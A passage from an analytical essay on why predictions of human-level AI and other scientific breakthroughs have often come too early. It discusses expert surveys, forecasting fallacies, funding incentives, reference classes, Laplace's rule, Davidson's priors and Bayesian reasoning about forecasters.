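| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, the chance of AGI doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. That is about 15 years later than AI Impacts' date of 2042, even though the panel answered more than a year later and its target leaves out physical work. The target is harder in other respects, such as requiring AI to beat a professional at the 90th percentile, which may explain part of the difference. The panel also includes people who don't do AI research.

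Another complication is that the institute often settles a question by polling the panel later, so it asks panelists to predict what share of the panel will choose a particular description of the world. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, an early report presented such answers as ordinary probabilities, and the institute corrected it. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", which is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance. A panelist could be sure that 23% of the panel will say this and also be sure that progress will not be rapid.

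A looser definition produces very different answers. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published AI research. It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% said that AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. A system could meet this definition and still fail at one occupation in ten, which would rule it out under the institute's definition. The survey was small, so the percentages are rough, but it shows how hard it will be to say when a timeline prediction has come true.

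### Scoring forecasts after the fact

Nobody can yet score these surveys on their main question. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasts for the next year or two have recently been too slow more often than too fast, a pattern also reported in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). But someone who underestimates AI's test scores next year may still expect human-level AI too soon.

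The closest available evidence comes from older forecasts about other technologies. In 2012 Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, an American consultancy, scored a large sample of published technology forecasts. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on other methods. In 2018 Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. They rated the forecasts as quite accurate overall, especially those about technologies that gather and process information.

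This is encouraging, but such accuracy ratings are hard to interpret, as Muehlhauser explained in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). Many old forecasts are too vague to score. A study that leaves them out measures only the forecasters who were willing to be precise, and if it includes them, the result depends on how generously the judges read them.

The judges must also decide how late a result can be and still count. The result Turing forecast for the imitation game took 1.5 times as long as he predicted. His forecast would be marked correct if the judges allowed an error of half the predicted wait, but not if they allowed only a third.

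Muehlhauser adds that few of the old forecasters gave probabilities, and that it is rarely possible to tell how difficult their forecasts were to get right. Suppose 80 of 100 forecasts say that an existing machine will get faster or cheaper, and the other 20 say that someone will invent a new machine. If all 80 come true and all 20 fail, the accuracy rate is 80%, but that rate doesn't show how reliable predictions of something new, such as human-level AI, are.

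## Why scientists expect answers too soon

Scientists seem overoptimistic partly because newspapers print bold dates and ignore cautious ones. But Simon did tell an audience to expect a computer chess champion by 1967, and Koch bet a case of wine on his date. No single explanation of such errors fits every case. Some explanations concern the problems, which looked easier than they were, and others concern how people plan and what they gain by promising a lot.

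### Mistaking a first step for progress

Bar-Hillel, who attacked the early hopes for machine translation, also coined the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that once an easy version of a problem is solved, the hard version needs only more of the same. Hubert Dreyfus applied the term to AI researchers who counted any improvement in their programs, however trivial, as progress towards AI. Mitchell recounts that Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

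The failed predictions of the 1950s followed successes on easy versions of hard problems. The General Problem Solver solved only tiny puzzles, and the 1954 translation program handled only sentences that Garvin had prepared it for. These versions left out whatever made the full problems hard, so success on them was almost no evidence about the full problems.

The first-step fallacy fits language models badly. Mitchell's examples of it include a description of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, as a "step toward general intelligence". Later models with the same basic design and extra training have reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad and written most of Anthropic's code. GPT-3 was therefore a step toward much more capable systems, whether or not this approach eventually produces human-level AI. The fallacy describes some failures accurately, but it is a poor guide to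 which demonstrations will lead to no further progress.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

The first of the four fallacies Mitchell described in 2021 is a general form of this mistake, the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a single scale. Recent AI has made this belief seem more plausible. Deep Blue could only play chess, but language models trained on the narrow task of predicting text can also translate, program and answer exam questions.

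The second fallacy she identifies is assuming that what people find easy will be easy for machines. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that our senses and muscles evolved over a billion years and now work so well that we don't notice the effort. He saw deliberate reasoning as a thin layer on top, which feels difficult because we are not very good at it. Simon had taken the opposite view, that everything interesting in cognition takes longer than the tenth of a second needed to recognise your mother.

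Mitchell's examples of things that are easy for people but hard for machines included holding a conversation, which language models now do well. But driverless cars still drive into construction zones, so Moravec's original claim about perception and movement has held up better than the broader version that includes conversation. Sceptics can also overestimate the difficulty of movement. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert's reply, mocks Dreyfus for arguing in 1967 that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong, and robot arms have since beaten amateur players.

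Moravec's paradox explains the order of results better than their timing. Mitchell lists chess and translation among the tasks that turned out to be relatively easy for machines, yet chess took four times as long as Simon predicted, and translating ordinary text took about 12 times as long as Dostert predicted.

The third fallacy is what AI researcher Drew McDermott called "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed that the program understands, which still needs to be proved. McDermott suggested naming the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something.

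Mitchell extends the warning about misleading names to benchmarks. By 2021 programs had beaten human scores on tests with names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation", and CNN had run the headline "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". Some of these programs used shortcuts. On a test that asks whether one sentence follows from another, for example, a program can score well by answering yes whenever the two share most of their words. Today's language models answer questions about most texts far better than those programs did, so the headline now looks more premature than absurd. The warning is still useful for products such as Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". But misleading names can't explain Turing's error, because he had no conversational program to name in 1950.

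The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain, and that a large enough computer with the right software could therefore be intelligent without a body. Mitchell points to research suggesting that abstract thought relies on the systems we use to sense and move. As an example of the fallacy, she quotes Hinton's remark that the largest networks had billions of connections and the brain had trillions, but that "the hardware people will fix that". Hinton was talking about understanding documents at a human level, and much larger networks have since become very good at working with documents.

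The case for calling this a fallacy has weakened more than the case for the second or third. Language models have no bodies, though they learned from text written by people who do, and evidence that human thought depends on a body doesn't show that machine thought must too. This fallacy is also the least useful for explaining failed predictions. Chess doesn't require a body, yet the date Simon predicted for computer chess was still far too early.

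### The planning fallacy

People are also too optimistic about tasks they understand well. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's belief that their own project will go to plan, even when they know that most similar projects ran late.

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) compared predicted and actual submission dates for 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing their honours theses. An interviewer telephoned each student and asked for the most accurate possible prediction of when they would submit. The students also predicted when they would submit if everything went as well as it could, and if everything went as badly as it could. The course coordinator then recorded when each thesis came in.

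| Prediction | Average days predicted | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The students actually took 55.5 days on average, a delay ratio of 55.5 ÷ 33.9 = 1.6. The true average was higher, because this figure excludes four students who still hadn't finished two terms later. The predictions were still informative, since students who expected to take longer generally did (a correlation of 0.77).

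Buehler and colleagues think people predict when they will finish by imagining how the work will go. Each step they imagine can be convincing even when the whole sequence is unlikely. If a project has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of going to plan, independently of the others, the chance that all ten do is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

A later experiment in the same paper supports this. Students predicted when they would finish a computer assignment. Those given no special instructions finished 1.3 days later than they predicted. A second group first described how close to the deadline they usually finished, typically about one day before, and still finished 1.0 days later than predicted. A third group also described how they could plausibly finish this assignment at their usual time. Their predictions were too late about as often as too early, so their average error was only 0.1 days, but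 their individual predictions were no more accurate.

Knowing about past delays was therefore not enough. People who finished late also tended to blame temporary causes specific to that assignment, which made the delay seem irrelevant to the next one. Markram similarly blamed the Human Brain Project's troubles partly on neuroscientists who weren't ready to unite.

Working in a group seems to make over-optimism worse. *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) reports two further studies by Buehler's team in which groups of business students were even more over-optimistic than individuals. If this applies to scientists, committees that draw up ten-year plans may be more over-optimistic than scientists working alone.

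The planning fallacy explains moderate delays best. Builders expected to finish the Sydney Opera House in six years and took sixteen, 2.7 times as long, and opera houses were already a familiar kind of building. Machine translation took 12 times as long as predicted, which probably needs another explanation. The fallacy also doesn't explain Rémi Coulom's estimate for Go. He was writing a Go program himself, so he should have been too optimistic, but his estimate was five times too long.

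### When experts judge well

Nobody gets much practice at predicting scientific breakthroughs. Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that an expert's skill depends partly on the task. According to a later review, he found good judgement among livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and chess masters, and poor judgement among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses and doctors were on both lists because they were skilled at some tasks but not others.

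Kahneman wrote that review, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, with Gary Klein, a psychologist who had spent much of his career studying how well experts decide. Kahneman had spent much of his own career showing the errors in people's judgment, and the two expected to disagree. Instead, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain reliable clues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough chances to learn them. Experienced nurses, for example, can sometimes detect a serious infection in a newborn before the blood test does, because the infection has early signs and the nurses have seen many sick babies.

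Human-level AI is hard to predict because nobody knows which present results are signs that it is near, and feedback is extremely slow. A researcher who makes ten-year predictions, waiting for the result of each before making the next, can learn from only four in a forty-year career. Armstrong and Sotala compared AI timeline predictions with a list of conditions that help experts, and found that they clearly met only one, which was that people expect some errors.

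Scientists' confidence doesn't help to identify which of their predictions will prove right. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost useless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Minsky's conviction in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation is similarly weak evidence that he had good reasons for believing it.

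Lack of skill explains why predictions are unreliable, but not why the famous ones were mostly too early. An unskilled forecaster could just as easily name dates that are too late.

### Hard work and new ideas

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between progress that comes from accumulated work, which they call grind, and progress that needs a new idea. Grind is easier to predict. Video games often come out late but rarely decades late, even though making one is creative work. But mathematicians seldom say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, because nobody can predict when someone will have the idea a proof needs.

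On this account, predictions fail when someone assumes that a problem needs only more work when it also needs a new idea. IARPA's mouse-brain programme needed both work and new ideas. The mapping was largely a matter of sustained work and went roughly to plan. The hoped-for leap in machine learning required somebody to understand what the cortex was computing, and it never came. If writing the right program also takes a new idea, it is the same mistake to predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers match the brain's processing power.

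Armstrong and Sotala overstate how predictable grind is. They cite Buehler and colleagues for the claim that managers estimate projects well when they aren't directly involved. But when Buehler's team asked other students to predict when someone else would finish the computer assignment, the students' guesses were 1.7 days too late on average and no more accurate overall than those of the people doing the work. Armstrong and Sotala also thought whole-brain emulation was one of the few routes to AI with a convincing case for needing only grind. That now looks doubtful, since nobody can reliably work out how most neurons behave from their structure.

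Driverless taxis don't fit the distinction well. By 2020 Waymo had a working service in one suburb, so the remaining work seemed to be mapping, testing and handling rare situations. High-volume service still took twice as long as Ford had predicted. A new idea can also produce a result sooner than expected, as it did with Go.

### Who benefits from an early date

A scientist who promises to build a brain in ten years is more likely to get a grant than one who promises to do it in forty. This can distort predictions even if everyone is honest. Suppose five teams sincerely estimate that a project will take 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 years, and it would actually take 20. The average estimate is correct, but if the funder chooses the fastest plan, the winning estimate is half the true time.

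Frégnac, a neuroscientist who criticized the Human Brain Project, thinks competition for money encouraged exaggeration in the project. In *How Blue is the Sky?* (2021), he blames the size of the prize, up to a billion euros for each project. He also says ten years is a convenient period to promise because it is short enough to persuade officials that they will live to see the result, and long enough that some new technology might make the plan work. If the project falls short, its leaders can say they needed more time or money, and by then the funder has spent too much to admit failure.

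Markram made more modest claims to some audiences than to others. Two years after his TED talk, he told *Science* that his team was really building a facility for making brain models, and that the result would be "far more boring" than the public hoped. According to Frégnac, Blue Brain later moved its official end date to 2050. If someone finishes a simulated human brain that year, the delay ratio for Markram's original ten-year prediction will be 4.1.

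Newspapers and companies have their own reasons to favour early dates. In 2015 the *Guardian* predicted in a headline that from 2020 its readers would become "a permanent backseat driver". A company raising money has to persuade investors that it will have something to sell before they lose patience, and General Motors gave its 2019 date for driverless taxis to investors. This is only circumstantial evidence of a motive, because it doesn't show what the company's executives privately expected.

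Incentives also can't explain optimistic predictions that brought scientists no reward. Roger Schank made his failed ten-year prediction to a colleague rather than a funder. Koch had only wine at stake in his bet, though he may have enjoyed the publicity.

### Promises that organise people

Some sociologists think such statements are more than forecasts. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that many scientific and technical ventures depend on promises about the future for momentum, especially before there is a useful product. Until then, the work still needs funding. The Dutch scholar Harro van Lente described how a promise can turn into an obligation. Once enough people accept that a technology is coming, researchers have to deliver it, and rivals feel they have to join in. Van Lente also co-wrote a 2006 editorial on the field, *The sociology of expectations in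 science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006).

Japan's Fifth Generation plan, for example, was badly wrong as a forecast but effective at organising people, since it led Japan, the United States and Britain to put money into advanced computing.

Promising progress can sometimes help bring it about. Moore's law, the projection that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals, gave chip makers a schedule to work to. Frégnac claims that they control the pace at will for commercial reasons, but this is too strong, because physics limits how small a working transistor can be.

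The sociology of expectations explains why people make and repeat promises better than it explains what happens next. Shared belief brought money to both chip making and brain simulation, but only the chip makers kept roughly to their schedule. The theory also does little to explain why some forecasters were too cautious about the MATH benchmark, since they were competing for accuracy and had no project to promote.

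### What ambitious goals buy

An unrealistic promise might still do some good if it raises money. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not part of the Human Brain Project, told *Nature* that the project might not have won funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". The money paid for useful work. For example, the project's researchers used its atlas to identify six previously unknown regions in the prefrontal cortex. O'Leary also credits the project with creating lasting communities of scientists.

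This defence is reasonable but incomplete, because it compares the project with no spending at all. A harder test is to compare it with what smaller projects would have done with the same €607 million. Fred Wolf, a physicist who left after signing the protest letter, said he would expect a conceptual breakthrough from a ten-year project and did not see one. A bold goal can also be specific. Frégnac points out that the Human Genome Project began with technology that could plausibly achieve its goal, and that the moon programme had an obvious test of success, the safe return of the astronauts.

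Failed promises can also harm people who did not make them. Frégnac wrote in 2021 that the Human Brain Project had taken most of Europe's supranational funding for brain research, and that this funding would not be renewed in the same form. As the project was ending, he worried that neuroscience might have its own version of an AI winter. Brown describes biotechnology researchers as "buffeted between cycles of hype and disappointment", though he allows that this may be an exaggeration. Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, after the expert-system boom had collapsed, and remembers being advised not to mention artificial intelligence in her job applications.

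## What past failures say about a new prediction

Anyone who claims that human-level AI is close will soon hear about the people who said so before. Muehlhauser had encountered the view that, because people had over-hyped AI repeatedly, today's projections were probably too optimistic as well. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Earlier claims that the answer was near turned out to be wrong.
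2. The new claim is of the same kind.
3. The new claim is therefore probably wrong.

People often judge a new case by how often similar cases have failed, and they are often right to. But applying this reasoning to a new prediction about AI or neuroscience requires a full count of earlier predictions and confidence that the new one resembles them, and both are hard to get.

### Whether the earlier claims failed

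Many past predictions of imminent breakthroughs failed. According to Hans Moravec, whom Muehlhauser quotes, McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. But to argue from past failures that a new prediction will probably fail, one must show that most past predictions failed, and famous failures are a poor guide to that because they aren't a representative sample. Muehlhauser puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, before most researchers grew wary of predicting early dates, so much of the bad record belongs to one generation.

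Some people of that generation were more cautious. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. He thought this left about 15 years in which people and computers would work as partners, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". No list of failed predictions includes this one, because a range that wide could hardly turn out to be wrong.

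The person making the argument also selects the examples. In a 2024 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discussed a popular online argument that AI would be safe because people had once feared coffee and it had turned out to be safe. He replied that people had worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. He also compared such arguments to predicting that one side will win a war because it has good tanks, since anyone looking for points in that side's favour will find a few.

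Failed AI predictions are more relevant to AI than coffee is, but how much more depends on the second premise.

### Which past cases are similar

A reference class is the set of past cases to which a new case is compared. Armstrong and colleagues observe that forecasters rarely justify their choice of class beyond saying that the cases seem alike. Suppose someone predicts that by 2034 AI will be able to do 90% of office jobs. There are at least four plausible classes, and they lead to different verdicts:

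- Predictions of human-level AI whose dates have passed were all wrong, on any strict definition, so this one looks hopeless.
- Predictions that a computer would master a particular intellectual skill, such as chess or translation, have mostly come true, but often decades late.
- Recent forecasts of AI test scores have often been too cautious, so 2034 might be too late.
- Forecasts that machines would replace drivers or radiologists came due too early, which matters if "able to do" really means "does".

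The first class looks the most relevant, but it is flawed because people only need to reach a goal like human-level AI once, and until they do, every prediction whose date has passed must be wrong.

In 1957, Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. If he had repeated the prediction every year, 21 predictions would have come due by the end of 1987, all of them wrong. But the one made in 1987 would have come true, because Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997.

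By 1987, predictions of a computer chess champion had failed repeatedly, but so would yearly predictions of a perpetual-motion machine, which would never come true. The failures alone can't distinguish the two cases, but other evidence could. Chess programs' ratings had risen steadily by the 1980s, and one program had reached master level in 1983. Simon had no comparable evidence in 1957.

### The genome and the atom

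The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to sequence human DNA in 15 years. In April 2003 its leaders announced that they had finished, which gives a delay ratio of (2003 − 1990) ÷ (2005 − 1990) = 0.87. They had left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not read. Another group completed those in 2022, and using that date the ratio is 2.1. The lower figure is fairer, because the 2003 sequence was what most biologists had been waiting for.

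Sceptics nevertheless cite the project as a failure. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the essayist Freddie deBoer recalls that very clever people were sure it would change human life for ever, and calls the consequences "notoriously underwhelming". He is right that medicine changed much more slowly than many people had promised, though doctors now routinely use DNA sequencing to diagnose rare diseases and choose cancer drugs. The predictions about sequencing came true, but those about medicine were too optimistic. A new prediction about AI can likewise be right about when the technology will arrive but too optimistic about how soon it will have its effects.

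The best-known error in the other direction came in September 1933, when Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of the chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence of fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, which made a chain reaction practical. A reactor was running in Chicago four years later.

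Astral Codex Ten repeats the common story that Rutherford declared chain reactions impossible within a day of Szilard's discovery. But Rutherford was talking about firing particles at atoms one by one, and he was right that this used far more energy than it produced. Like Coulom on Go, he judged the known method well but could not foresee its replacement. Szilard himself had not yet found an element that would sustain the reaction.

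Alexander once liked this story as a warning against ruling out superintelligence, but came to suspect that it was no better than the coffee argument. One wrong dismissal shows only that dismissals can be wrong, which few people deny. A stronger conclusion would require evidence that experts' dismissals are wrong more often than they are right, and nobody has counted how often they are wrong.

### Seventy years without success

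Another way to use the record is to ignore the predictions and count the years in which human-level AI did not arrive. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases. He imagined someone who knew nothing about the sun except that it had risen every day so far, and asked how confident that person should be that it would rise tomorrow.

Laplace's rule treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at the start that every chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After *n* trials with *s* successes, the chance that the next one succeeds is

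(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

If each year of AI research since 1956 is a trial, there had been 70 failures and no successes by 2026. The chance for the next year is therefore 1/72, and the chance of failure is 71/72. If that year fails too, the next has a 72/73 chance of failing, and so on. The chance of ten more failures is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

because each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 71/81 = 10/81, or about 12%.

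Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), points out a serious problem with using Laplace's rule to forecast AI. If each year counts as a trial and none has happened yet, the rule gives a 1/2 chance of success in the first year and a 10/11 chance, or 91%, within ten years. Anyone who had applied it at Dartmouth in 1956 would have been far too optimistic. The answer also depends on the length of a trial. With monthly trials, the ten-year chance rises to 120/121, or 99%.

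Davidson's remedy is to choose a more sensible chance for the first year. If that chance is 1/*N*, then after *n* failures the chance for the next year is 1 ÷ (*N* + *n*), using the same weight for each failure as Laplace did. His preferred starting figure for AI is 1/300, so after 70 failures the chance is 1/370. The chance of ten more failures is

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

which leaves a 10/379 chance of success, or about 2.6%.

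Before any failures, the same method would have given a chance of 10/309, or 3.2%, for the first ten years. Seventy years of failure lowered the ten-year chance only to 2.6%. That figure is low almost entirely because of the assumption that ambitious research rarely succeeds in any given year, so a sceptic who relies on this method should defend that assumption instead of pointing to the 70 years.

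Davidson drew on four reference classes to choose the first-year chance. The last column applies each figure to the ten years from 2026.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 7.8% |
| The same class, conservative estimate | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 4.0% |
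| Inventions that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% |

Davidson considers the first class the most informative. The 11 successes he lists in it took a median of 75 years. If AI took that long, it would succeed in 2031, so 70 years without success is not unusual even for research that eventually works. But he acknowledges that the list leaves out projects that failed.

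Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak. One reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of his method, is more critical, calling the method "useless" and arguing that a "first trial" at building human-level AI is not a clear-cut event with a sensible probability. That seems too harsh, because the method shows how little the count of failures matters. But nobody can check the 1/300 figure, and Davidson allows anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100. When he counted growth in researchers or computing power instead of calendar years, his estimates rose by a factor of two to four.

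### Evidence about current systems

Both calculations use only one fact about AI, that it has not yet reached human level. They would give the same answers in 2026 if the best conversational program were still ELIZA. In 2021 Davidson thought that leaving out the capabilities of existing systems made his near-term figures too high, because those systems were so far from human level. Now that AI systems win Olympiad gold medals, leaving out their capabilities may make the figures too low.

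Bayes' rule is the standard way to add such evidence. In its simplest form,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the abilities of today's systems are ten times as likely if human-level AI will arrive within ten years as if it won't. This evidence would multiply Davidson's odds of 10 to 369 (a probability of 10/379, or 2.6%) by ten, giving 100 to 369, or a 21% chance. Starting from Laplace's figure, it would give 58%. To raise 2.6% to an even chance, the evidence would have to be about 37 times as likely if human-level AI is near as if it isn't. People who disagree about dates could usefully argue about this ratio.

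### Forecasters who cry wolf

Bayes' rule also shows how much weight to give someone who predicts breakthroughs too readily. Suppose, again with invented percentages, that a certain breakthrough has a 5% chance of coming within ten years, and that three forecasters have different habits of prediction.

| Forecaster | Announces it if it is near | Announces it if it is not | Chance after an announcement | Chance after silence |
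|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60% | 5% | 39% | 2.2% |
| Too ready | 90% | 60% | 7.3% | 1.3% |
| Always announces | 100% | 100% | 5% | Never silent |

For the second forecaster, the chance after an announcement is

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 0.045 ÷ 0.615 = 7.3%

About 93% of this forecaster's announcements are wrong, yet each one still raises the chance that the breakthrough is near from 5% to 7.3%. An announcement would be evidence against the breakthrough only if the forecaster made it more often when the breakthrough was far off than when it was near, which bad forecasters rarely do. If a forecaster always announces a breakthrough, the announcement provides no evidence, and the estimate should stay at 5%.

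Ten independent announcements from forecasters of the second kind would raise the chance to 75%. But such forecasters have often seen the same demonstration and read one another's predictions, so the tenth announcement may add almost no evidence beyond the first.

### How people used the record in 2026

deBoer sets predictions about AI beside a long history of religious and political movements that expected the world to be transformed. People in every period, he argues, are tempted to think that they live in the most important one, and the best bet anyone can make is that tomorrow will be more or less like today. That bet usually wins, but it would also have won on nearly every day between Rutherford's speech and the discovery of fission. It is a poor way to judge whether something will change within ten years.

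In 2026 deBoer made a more testable claim. He offered Alexander a wager that the American economy would stay basically "normal" until February 2029. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, he explains that he chose economic measures because vague terms such as AGI let people "move the goalposts endlessly". The forum post *zeshen's shortform* lists some of the conditions that must hold for deBoer to win:

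- Unemployment is no higher than 18%.
- At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force.
- No official category of occupation has lost half its jobs.
- Output, after inflation, is between 30% below and 35% above its level in February 2026.
- Productivity has not grown by more than 8% in any one year.

These tests are clear but very easy to pass. American unemployment stayed below 15% even in the worst month of the 2020 pandemic, and output would have to grow by more than 10% a year to exceed the upper limit. The forum post's writer would take deBoer's side on everything except the occupations, because a small category could easily lose half its jobs.

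Alexander expects rapid progress, but he could be right about AI and still lose this bet, because it mostly tests how fast businesses adopt AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also gives a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of those jobs less than three years after that. If the two estimates are independent, the chance of AGI by 2027 followed by such rapid adoption is about 6%, and the change might still come after the bet ends.

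Alexander relies mainly on a trend measured by METR, a research group that estimates the longest tasks AI models can complete half the time, measuring length by how long a task takes skilled people. He gives less weight to the record of past failures. It is part of the reason he leaves a 25% chance for dates after 2045, and he says he prefers the later of two colleagues' forecasts partly for "cowardly Outside View reasons", meaning that he takes into account how such predictions usually turn out. This is a reasonable use of the record, though he doesn't say how much it changed his numbers.

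Others point to an individual's record instead. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) introduces Daniel Kokotajlo's own assessment of an essay he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Success in forecasting five years of chatbot progress is weak evidence that someone can predict when machines will reach human level. According to Sarma and colleagues, Kokotajlo moved the date in his later forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. I. J. Good also pushed his dates back in the 1960s, but Kokotajlo's one revision is not enough to show a pattern.

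In a review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for a range of dates rather than rely on a single one. They rate growth in computing power and investment as robust signals, and specific dates as weak ones. But they also repeat the claim that experts' AI predictions look just like non-experts', which rested on the misread column that Grace found in 2016. Language models drafted most of the review, and the error remained after people checked it.

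### Questions to ask of a new claim

Three questions help show whether a new prediction resembles the failed ones in ways that matter. Is there a test that would settle whether the prediction came true? Is there a measured trend towards the target? Does anyone know what steps remain? The table applies these questions to some earlier predictions. They are easier to answer in hindsight, so the table illustrates the questions but can't prove that they work.

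| Prediction | Resolution test | Measured trend | Remaining steps known | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess champion (Simon, 1957) | Yes | No | No | 4 |
| Human genome sequence (1990) | Yes | Yes | Mostly | 0.87 |
| Neural signature of consciousness (Koch, 1998) | Partly | No | No | At least 1.12 |
| Simulated human brain (Markram, 2009) | No | Computer power only | No | At least 1.7 |
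| Computer victory at Go (Coulom, 2014) | Yes | Yes | Seemed so | 0.2 |

As Coulom's estimate shows, a clear target and a steady trend do not guarantee an accurate date.

When a claim comes with no test that would settle it, Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for the most reasonable version that could be proved false. They apply this to the argument that no "universal intelligence" can exist because no program can outperform every other in every possible situation. The argument rules out very little, though it sounds like proof that AI is impossible. A program could still outperform people in every situation that people ever meet.

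A claim about a distant goal can also be tested along the way. Sarma and colleagues propose that governments rethink any assumption of a long wait if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. Someone who expects a long wait should be willing to say beforehand whether such results would change their mind.

A trend is only useful for prediction if it is likely to continue and leads to the predicted breakthrough. Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would still have appeared. Moore's law does fairly well on this test, since it is hard to think of a small change that would have stopped chips from improving. The economist Robin Hanson's forecast of an AI revolution does worse because it depends on the spacing of earlier revolutions, such as the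 agricultural and industrial ones, and a different climate or less coal in Europe could have changed their dates.

METR's trend is harder to judge. Sarma and colleagues cite a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and METR has since reported a faster pace. But METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer than 16 hours, or about two working days. Most jobs involve projects lasting weeks or months, so anyone forecasting from this trend has to assume it continues well beyond the measured range.

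The hardest question to settle about human-level AI is which steps remain. The scientists sequencing the genome mainly had to do more of the same work at lower cost. Szilard lacked something he needed, but he knew what it was. AI researchers disagree about whether larger versions of current systems will be enough or whether a new idea is needed, and Astral Codex Ten lists memory and continuous learning among the things that could still hold AI back. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that beats people in 80% of fields could be very close to human level or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. Bar-Hillel gave a similar warning about machine translation in 1960.
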